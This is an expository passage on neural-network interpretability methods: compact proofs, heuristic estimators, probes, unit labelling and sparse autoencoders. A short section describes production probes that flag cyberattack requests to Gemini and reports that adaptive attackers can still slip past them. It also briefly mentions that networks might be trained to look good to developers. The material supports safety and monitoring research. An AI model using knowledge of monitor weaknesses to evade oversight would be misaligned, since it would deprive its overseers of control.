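A sufficient reason depends on the range allowed for each input, which a person has to choose. If x1 can go up to 4 instead of 3, x2 = 1 no longer guarantees a "yes", because (4, 1) gives −0.5. The only sufficient reason at (2, 1) is then both inputs together, even though the network and its prediction haven't changed.

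The range may also include inputs that could never occur. Suppose x1 is the number of visits a patient made to a clinic this year and x2 is the number they have ever made, so x1 can't exceed x2. The second unit then never turns on, and the output is "yes" for every possible patient. A verifier that allowed all values from 0 to 3 would still return x2 = 2 as the sufficient reason at (1, 2). This is correct for the stated range but misleading about patients, because their output is "yes" even when no input is fixed.

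The same problem affects images. If each pixel in an image of a handwritten digit can vary by 0.25, the allowed range includes many speckled patterns that no pen would make. It excludes moving the digit one pixel to the left, which can change the pixels along its edges by much more than 0.25. Verifiers usually work with such ranges because they are easy to write down, but the ranges may not match the changes people care about.

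A proof also treats the inputs as plain numbers. It can establish that 71 pixels guarantee the answer "3", but a person has to look at the pixels to see whether they form part of a stroke. If a medical network relied on an artefact of image quality, a verifier could return the artefact's pixels as a valid sufficient reason, and it would take medical knowledge to judge whether the network should rely on them.

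### Proving how often a network is right

A sufficient reason concerns one prediction, but one can also prove a statement about all of a network's predictions, such as how often they are correct. The obvious way is to run the network on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing how a network works allows a "compact proof", one that takes much less computation.

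Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The task, Max-of-4, has 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to check one by one. It also has an exact definition of the right answer, which a proof of accuracy needs. Nobody has such a definition for "this is a picture of a coat". On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

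Such a network is simple enough to write out almost completely. It makes its prediction at the last position, and the scores for the 64 possible answers are

scores = a1·OV(t1) + a2·OV(t2) + a3·OV(t3) + a4·OV(t4) + direct(t4)

Here t1 to t4 are the four numbers and a1 to a4 are the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The formula leaves out the small effects of a number's position. An attention head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. Q and K form the QK circuit, which determines the attention weights by comparing the last number with each of the four. V and O form the OV circuit, which determines what an attended number adds to the scores. The last term, which Gross and colleagues call the direct path, is what the last number contributes without passing through the head.

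Multiplying out the weights turns the main part of each circuit into a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. Gross and colleagues examined these tables for one network and found that, in the QK table, attention hardly depended on the last number but grew steadily with the number attended to. Across all 151 networks, a number received on average about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the OV table, the largest entries were on the diagonal, so attending to 30 mainly raised the score for 30.

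For the input 10, 30, 12, 29, this pattern puts about 77% of the attention on 30 and nearly all the rest on 29, so the model should predict 30. The split is closer for the input 29, 30, 29, 29, where the three 29s together get about 47% of the attention and 30 gets the other 53%.

### Assuming the worst about everything else

This account of the network is only approximate, because position has a small effect, the direct path adds a little to each score, and the tables do not fit the pattern perfectly. Researchers usually test such an account by ablation, which means removing whatever it does not explain and checking whether the network still works. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

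A proof must account for the unexplained parts of a network, because they might cause errors on inputs nobody tried. Gross and colleagues therefore describe a proof as a worst-case ablation, which sets each unexplained part to whichever value would most hurt the network's performance. If the right answer still has the highest score, the network must be right on that input. Otherwise, the proof counts the input as an error, even though the network may handle it correctly.

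The proofs that need the least computation rely heavily on this idea, while the intermediate proof uses it only a little. The intermediate proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. In the input 10, 30, 12, 29, a mixture of 10 and 12 cannot harm the prediction more than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). The number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, which is why it is called the "cubic proof". It also assumes that the numbers come in the worst possible order.

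The sub-cubic proofs don't check even those combinations. They treat every number well below the largest as the most harmful such number, and they use the worst direct contribution of any last number in every case. Some also replace the QK table with its one dominant pattern and bound the remainder.

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) |
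| Cubic | 0.953 | 2^25 (about 34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 0.70 | 2^21 (about 2 million) |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 0.35 | 2^21 (about 2 million) |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting computation by another factor of sixteen lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy is the same in each case, so the guarantees drop only because the proofs establish less of it.

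The averaging step in the last row addresses a problem seen in the crude bound on the small network, which combined h1 at x1 = 0 with h2 at x1 = 3. When two terms depend on the same quantity, taking the worst case of each separately can give that quantity two values at once. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average part of one term into the other before taking the worst cases. This step alone doubles the certified accuracy.

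If the cubic proof certifies an input, we know that the output is correct and that neither the order of the numbers nor the mixture of smaller ones could have changed it. We cannot learn this from the overall figure of 0.953, because it does not show which inputs the proof covers.

### Small errors and empty bounds

The dominant pattern in the QK table is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the table with that pattern introduces little error. The table is a product of several matrices, and a proof would need even less computation if it simplified each matrix first and never multiplied them out in full. But when Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the certified accuracy became trivial.

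A worst-case bound assumes that all the small errors push in the same harmful direction. If 100 unrelated errors are each either +1 or −1, their sum is typically around 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that they partly cancel. The gap grows over several multiplications, because each step can magnify the assumed error from the step before. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the errors cancel, other than that they have no common cause. If so, the problem will be much worse in deep networks than in theirs, which had only one layer.

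Their results suggest that a better account of a network gives a better proof. Among proofs that relied on the dominant QK pattern, certified accuracy tended to be higher for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. A bound can therefore be used to grade an interpretation, and a person cannot raise the grade just by making the interpretation sound more persuasive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four kinds of method and single out compact proofs as promising because these proofs take many explanatory virtues into account. Their verdict is not fully independent, since Jaburi contributed the text of one of the proofs.

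Gross and colleagues found the pattern by looking at the tables of one trained network, checked it on the others and then designed proofs around it. They say that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight. The guarantee does not depend on the pattern being right, because the mathematical argument is valid for any weights. If the pattern had been wrong, the calculation would have certified a low accuracy, but never one above the true accuracy. Someone still has to find a good account of how the network works before designing such a proof, and this is harder for larger networks.

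### Replacing worst cases with best guesses

Gross and colleagues suggest that the compounding errors might be avoided by giving up certainty and asking what is typical. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation that funded their project, has been working on this idea. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical program, called a heuristic estimator, that would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and return a best guess. It resembles a proof checker, except that the arguments do not have to prove what the quantity is.

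Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be any of 0 to 9, so the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the guess to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to 78, the exact sum. The estimator treats the digits as independent until it is given an argument that they are connected. Applying the same presumption to a network would let unrelated errors largely cancel, whereas a proof would have to add them up.

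Because a best guess can be wrong, it needs some standard to meet. Christiano and colleagues propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was too low, it should already have raised the estimate. They have trouble turning this into a workable rule. They show that one precise version is computationally intractable for estimating the average of a product of correlated, normally distributed numbers, at least for a simple class of estimators.

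The centre has made more progress on a narrower problem, estimating a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method is to describe how the activations in each layer are distributed, then calculate how the next layer changes that distribution. Suppose the small network's inputs, x1 and x2, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x1 + x2 − 1 has mean −1 and variance 2, and x1 − x2 has mean 0 and variance 2. A standard formula gives the average of a normally distributed number after ReLU, which is about 0.200 for h1 and 0.564 for h2. The average score is therefore 2 × 0.200 − 3 × 0.564 + 0.5, or about −0.79.

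This answer is exact because both units receive normally distributed numbers. In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers are not normally distributed, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track quantities called cumulants. The first two kinds describe the means, variances and correlations of the activations, and the higher ones describe how far their distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but gives a better estimate when the network is wide enough.

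Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with random weights and 256 units per layer. They compared it with sampling, which runs random inputs through the network and averages the outputs. For the same amount of computation, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With roughly the computation needed to run 5,695 inputs, its relative error was under 30% for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, which sampling would almost certainly miss with the same amount of computation.

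These results are strong, but they are for random networks, which have not learned anything. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only before training, and that trained networks will need a way to separate the structure learned in training from the randomness left in the weights. An earlier project at the centre estimated the probability of rare outputs. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that project, methods that use a network's internals beat plain sampling, and the team later moved to random networks because they are simpler.

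The Alignment Research Center conjectures more broadly that knowledge of a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10^−18, whereas without that knowledge they would need about 10^18 samples.

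The estimates in this programme have to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they can't rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose an initial argument puts the average output at zero, and then 100 tested inputs all give 1. An ordinary statistician would guess that the average is close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, leaving the rest at zero, unless it was also given an argument that explained the pattern.

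The Alignment Research Center intends such an argument for an algorithm to read, and expects that it might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. It could therefore meet the first three tests for an explanation but fail the fourth, that a person can follow it. That may not matter to someone who wants to know how often a network will fail, but it is little help to a patient asking about a diagnosis.

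*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes gaps in the centre's work. The centre has no clear definition of "mechanistic", and it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and passing it to an estimator. It has only begun to consider real data, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which do not follow a known formula. The researcher would learn the distribution of such inputs from samples and use mechanistic reasoning only for the network, because training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the data that way.

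One part of the programme concerns individual predictions. An explanation of why a network usually does well might also reveal when it has done well on a particular input for an unusual reason. The researcher writes that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

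## Finding what a neuron or direction responds to

Gross and colleagues could design their compact proofs only after they had found a pattern inside a trained network. In larger networks, researchers usually look for patterns by recording the activations at a chosen place in the network for every input in a dataset, then summarising the recordings.

We can read the activation of a single hidden unit, or neuron, or the activation along a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. To get the activation along a direction, we multiply each unit's activation by the direction's weight for that unit and add the results. For example, the last step of the small network takes the activation along the direction (2, −3), which is 2·h1 − 3·h2, and adds 0.5. In a language model, we also have to choose a layer and a position in the text.

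The simplest summary is a list of the inputs that activate the unit most. If they have something in common, the researcher can conclude that, within this dataset, the unit responds most strongly to inputs of that kind. The list gives no information about inputs that activate the unit more weakly, which are usually the great majority, or about inputs unlike those in the dataset.

Another common summary is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. If a probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property, at least for inputs similar to the training data. Neither a list nor a probe shows what the rest of the network does with the activations.

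### Three inputs on one line

Suppose we run the small network on only three inputs.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| (3, 1.5) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 | yes |

The network multiplies h2 by −3, yet on this data a high h2 goes with "yes". The input with the highest h2 has the highest score, and a probe that answers "yes" whenever h2 is above 0.75 is always right. The fitted formula 3·h2 − 1.5 matches the score exactly but gives h2 the wrong sign. Similarly, raising x1 alone lowers the score at (2, 1), although the score equals 1.5·x1 − 1.5 on this data.

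This happens because x2 is always half of x1 in the data, so the two inputs never vary separately. When x1 rises by 1 and x2 by 0.5, h1 rises by 1.5 and adds 3 to the score, while h2 rises by 0.5 and subtracts 1.5, so the score still rises by 1.5. A thousand more points on the line between (1, 0.5) and (3, 1.5) would fit the same misleading formulas exactly.

The probe is wrong on some inputs off the line. At (2, 0), h2 is 2 but the output is "no", and at (1, 2), h2 is 0 but the output is "yes". Of the five inputs used to introduce the network, (4, 1) and (2, 0) have the highest h2, and both get a "no". A researcher who had only those five would correctly conclude that h2 counts against "yes". Setting h2 to zero at (2, 1) would confirm this, since the score would rise to 4.5, but that changes the computation instead of just recording it.

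The probe still reliably predicts the output for inputs on that line, but it doesn't explain why the network outputs "yes".

### Labelling units in image networks

At first, researchers mostly read activations by hand. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers studying recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one step at a time, found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this process for image networks. They assembled images in which people had marked more than a thousand visual concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours, usually pixel by pixel.

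For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of image locations. They compared those locations with the areas that people had labelled for each concept, dividing the area of overlap by the total area that either covered. They counted the unit as a detector for any concept with a ratio above 0.04.

That threshold is low. If a unit's marked area and the labelled lamps each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough to pass (8/192 is about 0.042), so a "lamp detector" may respond mostly to other things. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold did not alter how networks ranked. This supports comparisons between networks but does not make any one unit's label more accurate.

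They also asked people to judge the labels for AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognise places. The test covered units whose descriptions people had already agreed on. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because the method can only name concepts labelled in its dataset, which had few words for the simple patterns found in that layer.

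Bau and colleagues then tested whether single units match human concepts more often than random directions do. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random combinations of them, chosen so that the next layer could undo the mixing and the network would classify every image as before. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so in this network single units matched concepts far more often. The result also shows that a layer can become much harder to interpret while the learned function stays the same.

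Networks mostly use units in combination, and researchers later developed activation atlases to show which combinations are common. To make one, they recorded a layer's activations at one random location in each of a million images and arranged the recordings on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then averaged the activations in each cell of the map, estimated which classes each average favoured, and generated a picture that would produce it.

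In one atlas, made for the image classifier InceptionV1, a cell that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked partly like a baseball. The researchers suspected that the network used the same detector for red stitching on a white ball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and the top class changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". When they tried ten such patches for various pairs of classes, each on 1,000 images, about two in five images switched to the intended class.

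Few interpretations of activations have passed such a clear test. The prediction was unlikely to come true by chance, and the researchers checked it by changing the input. However, the atlas also included estimates of how each activation affected the class scores. The researchers chose their examples by hand from a single network, and some patches worked less well, such as noodles added to a picture of a frying pan to make it look more like a wok.

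### One direction, several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset. They ran BERT, an early transformer that turns text into vectors, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded a vector of 768 numbers from the final layer.

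In the Quora dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as one by Johnny Cash. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. The top sentences from any one dataset would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron.

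To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each of 87 sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether those sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
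| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern for a neuron is weak evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent anything in particular.

BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close neighbours, and resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. The four datasets also occupy different parts of the vector space, so the group of sentences furthest along a given direction differs between them. The annotators probably contributed too, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

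Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a stable meaning. They divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly each one activated a neuron, then counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. In a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The pattern held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than expected by chance. This method uses the whole range of activations, so a few similar sentences at the extreme are less likely to distort the result.

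These results seem to conflict with those of Bau and colleagues, who found that random directions were much harder to interpret than units. A likely reason is that AlexNet applies ReLU to each unit separately, which gives single units a special role, whereas the BERT vectors come from the residual stream, where no such function is applied to each coordinate. The studies also defined a pattern differently, with Bau and colleagues requiring overlap with a labelled concept across a whole dataset and the BERT study requiring only that ten sentences have something in common.

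Before using a neuron's label to explain a prediction, one has to check that the input resembles the data the label came from. If neuron 221 is active on a sentence from a legal contract, the Quora examples are no reason to think the sentence is related to songs.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe can be accurate because it has learned the task itself. Suppose a probe has to predict each word's part of speech. If the activations identify the word, the probe can memorise each word's usual part of speech, even if the network represents nothing about grammar.

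Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT.

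| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer seems best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

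*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but criticises the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. A probe that only memorises therefore does best on this artificial task. This is a good reason not to treat selectivity as an exact measure of what a network represents, but the control task still shows when a probe is powerful enough to succeed by memorising.

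The right control depends on the shortcut available to the probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, so they had picked up more than position. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

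### Probes as monitors

For some purposes, a probe only needs to make accurate predictions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when someone was asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Google can act on a probe's warning whether or not Gemini uses the information the probe reads.

Probes require little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. The best probes classified prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro did when asked to, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also tried a combined system that used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and passed uncertain cases to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins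 of uncertainty were wide. This work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in public versions of Gemini.

The main difficulty was again a change of dataset. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts took much more compute. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, which can hide a short harmful passage in a long document. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.005 in a prompt of 10,000. One of the new designs takes the highest score instead, which is 5 in both cases.

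These changes helped with long prompts but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the probe. A probe that is accurate on ordinary traffic may therefore still fail against someone trying to fool it.

### Information that the network does not use

A network may carry information that has no effect on its output. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x2), to the small network and give it an outgoing weight of zero. A probe on h3 could recover any positive value of x2 exactly, but h3 would never affect the score.

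Information about the input can also be present in a layer before any training. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) gave a network a list of ones and zeros. While the weights were still random, they could decode one of those values from the layer just before the output with at least 98% accuracy, because the network had preserved it from the input.

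Recent work on language models has found similar gaps. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports on probes for hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In all seven models tested, pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected none of the false answers. The push may have been too crude, so this result does not prove that the models ignored the information, but it gives no evidence that the probes had found a way to control the errors. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's own confidence in its output detected hallucinations better than the probe did. The probe's advantage was that it could raise a warning before the model had written anything.

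In a related finding, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) showed in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour. They argue that one cannot identify the important features from the probe's weights alone.

A probe may also detect a property closely related to the intended one. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied this in arithmetic, where one quantity often determines another. Calculating 23 × 17 = 391 by hand starts with 3 × 7 = 21, which determines both the last digit of the answer (1) and the carry (2). A probe for the last digit could therefore succeed by detecting the 21. The three-point dataset has the same problem in an extreme form, since x1, x2, h1, h2 and the score all determine one another.

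Kumar and colleagues had three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B) add and multiply numbers from 0 to 99, and read the activations at the equals sign. They asked four questions about each quantity:

- Can a probe decode it?
- Do the activations form a recognisable shape, such as a helix, as the quantity changes?
- Does the shape belong to that quantity or to a related one?
- Does changing the activations within that shape affect the answer?

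To find out which quantity a shape belonged to, they removed the directions associated with related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger or weaker.

They counted each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing as a separate case. Without preprocessing, 89% of 1,620 cases were decodable. This test is lenient, since it requires only that the average activation varies with the quantity by more than chance. They could test ownership in 1,330 cases across all the preprocessing settings, and in 81% of these the shape seemed to come from a related quantity. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases, about 3.5%, passed all four tests.

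That figure probably underestimates how often probes are right, because a case had to clear a strict threshold at every stage, and the ownership test depends on which related quantities the researchers listed. Shapes that came from a related quantity also affected the answer about as often as other shapes did. In those cases the model may well have used what the probe found, but the researcher would have mislabeled it.

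### Why easy features stand out

Activation reading can also miss a feature that the network uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether one particular value was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other values was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new lists.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose output depended equally on the answers to an easy question and a hard one. The easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variation in the layer just before the output, while the hard answer accounted for only about 5%. Even the units that carried information about the hard answer usually responded more to the easy one, so a list of their top-activating inputs would probably lead a researcher to the easy question.

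Principal component analysis, a common way to simplify activations, keeps only the directions along which they vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept the top two directions, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard one were no better than guesses. It did better on the hard question only when they kept at least four directions. Someone who looked at a plot of the top two would have concluded that the network answered only the easy question.

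Hard features account for less variation than easy ones partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways, so the relevant activity can be spread over several patterns. Features that were rare in the training data also accounted for less variation than common ones, even when the network had learned them equally well.

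The bias is not universal. In one experiment, ResNet image classifiers represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. Some combinations of training settings also slightly favoured the hard feature. Since we cannot assume that the bias always runs in the same direction, it is safest to treat a feature's strength in the activations as an unreliable guide to its importance.

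Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the network used the weaker signal by changing the activations along the direction for the hard answer. This reversed the network's answer to the hard question on every test input without affecting its answer to the easy one, and required a smaller change than reversing the easy answer. They warn that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, may also overlook weak features, because their training rewards reproducing the largest variations.

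## Splitting activations into features and describing them in words

Researchers must choose a property or a unit to examine before they can use a probe or a list of top-activating inputs. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from recorded activations without that choice, and researchers then try to describe in words what activates each direction. Newer methods use a language model to describe the activations directly, without a dictionary.

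### Why one neuron can have several meanings

InceptionV1 seemed to use one detector for both baseball stitching and sharks' mouths. A common explanation for such mixtures is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as a formula for an activation vector x:

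x = a1·f1 + a2·f2 + … + am·fm

Each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's strength on the current input. The strengths are never negative, and most are zero. The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of values in x.

For example, two activations can hold three features, A, B and C, if their directions are evenly spaced around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, we project the two activations onto its direction and replace a negative result with zero.

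| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature occurs alone, but two features occurring together appear at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together. The first activation responds to all three features, so anyone who studied it alone would find a mixture of them.

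A post from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that language models place the days of the week in order around a circle. This arrangement is not arbitrary, as it would be if features only shared the available space. Even a perfect label for each day's direction would leave out the order, which later layers may well use.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to reproduce the activations of the network under study, whose own weights stay fixed. It has two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the vector:

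z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both weight matrices and both sets of constants to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the recorded activations:

(squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ·(sum of the strengths in z)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features in proportion to their strength. The number λ sets the trade-off between them. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for instance, keeps the k strongest and sets the rest to zero.

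Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions on activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. Each vector has 2,304 numbers, and between 80 and 320 features are active at a time. An explanation of one prediction can therefore list at most a few hundred features, plus an error term for the part of the activation the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers give a language model the text excerpts that activate a feature and ask it to write a description. They then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three scoring methods. In "detection", a language model uses the description to pick out the excerpts that activate the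 feature. In "fuzzing", it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In the older "simulation" method, it predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, which takes more compute.

A high score means the description fits the feature's pattern of activity. Neither the score nor the training objective depends on what the later layers do with the feature.

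### Features of the activations or of the model

An autoencoder is trained to find directions that describe the activations compactly, but the rest of the network may use different directions. The autoencoder could therefore find features of the activations that the network doesn't use. This can happen in at least four ways.

The activations may have structure that comes from the data and plays no part in the computation. If all of a network's inputs lie on a complicated curve, the activations will also lie on a curve, and an autoencoder will describe it, even if the network treats its two input values as unrelated. When x2 was always half of x1 in the small network, for example, the hidden activations lay on a line in the direction (3, 1), so one feature in that direction plus a constant would rebuild them perfectly. But the network computes its score along (2, −3), about 75 degrees away.

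The autoencoder's dictionary may also be finer or coarser than the model's own. A network might handle a curve with 100 directions, closely spaced where precision matters, while an autoencoder with 500 features cuts the same curve into 500 short pieces. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve found in a language model that arranged words by how well they rhymed with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An autoencoder covered the curve with 23 features. Their automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and closing HTML tags, but none mentioned rhyme.

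The penalty can also favour features that combine properties the network uses separately. Suppose a network represents blue and red squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. With one activation each for blue, red, square and circle, a blue square is (1, 0, 1, 0). A dictionary with a separate feature for each property needs two features at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A dictionary with a joint feature for each object needs only "blue square", at a strength of about 1.41 if every direction has length 1. Both dictionaries rebuild all four objects perfectly, so the penalty favours the joint features. Someone might then explain a prediction by the "blue square" feature, even if the later layers had used only the colour.

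Finally, a computation can leave by-products in the activations. Ten ReLU units can approximate x² for x between 0 and 10:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2·ReLU(x − 9)

At x = 3 this gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, and the error is never more than 0.25. The next layer uses only this sum, which is the activation along (1, 2, 2, …, 2). The activations alone do not distinguish this direction from any other in the ten-dimensional space, so an autoencoder may well find features for stretches of the input instead, such as "x is between 3 and 4". In this small example we can read the right direction directly off the outgoing weights, but that would be much harder in a layer where thousands of such computations shared the same neurons.

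### How strong the argument is

Researchers can try to distinguish these cases by changing a feature and measuring the effect on the output. If the network ignores a curve, moving the activations along it should not affect the output, as long as the change doesn't disturb the directions the network uses. Gradients can also help. In the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations is (1, 2, 2, …, 2) at every input, which directly gives the direction the network uses.

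These are good tests, but they use information about what happens after the layer, which an autoencoder lacks according to the argument. Testing the output also does little to distinguish the direction the model uses from one close to it, because both will have much the same effect.

Several levels of description may also be valid. A network computes with numbers, so "red" and "red square" are both translations into human terms. Adding the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the effect of red objects in general, and for some purposes it is enough to know that the model represents redness at all.

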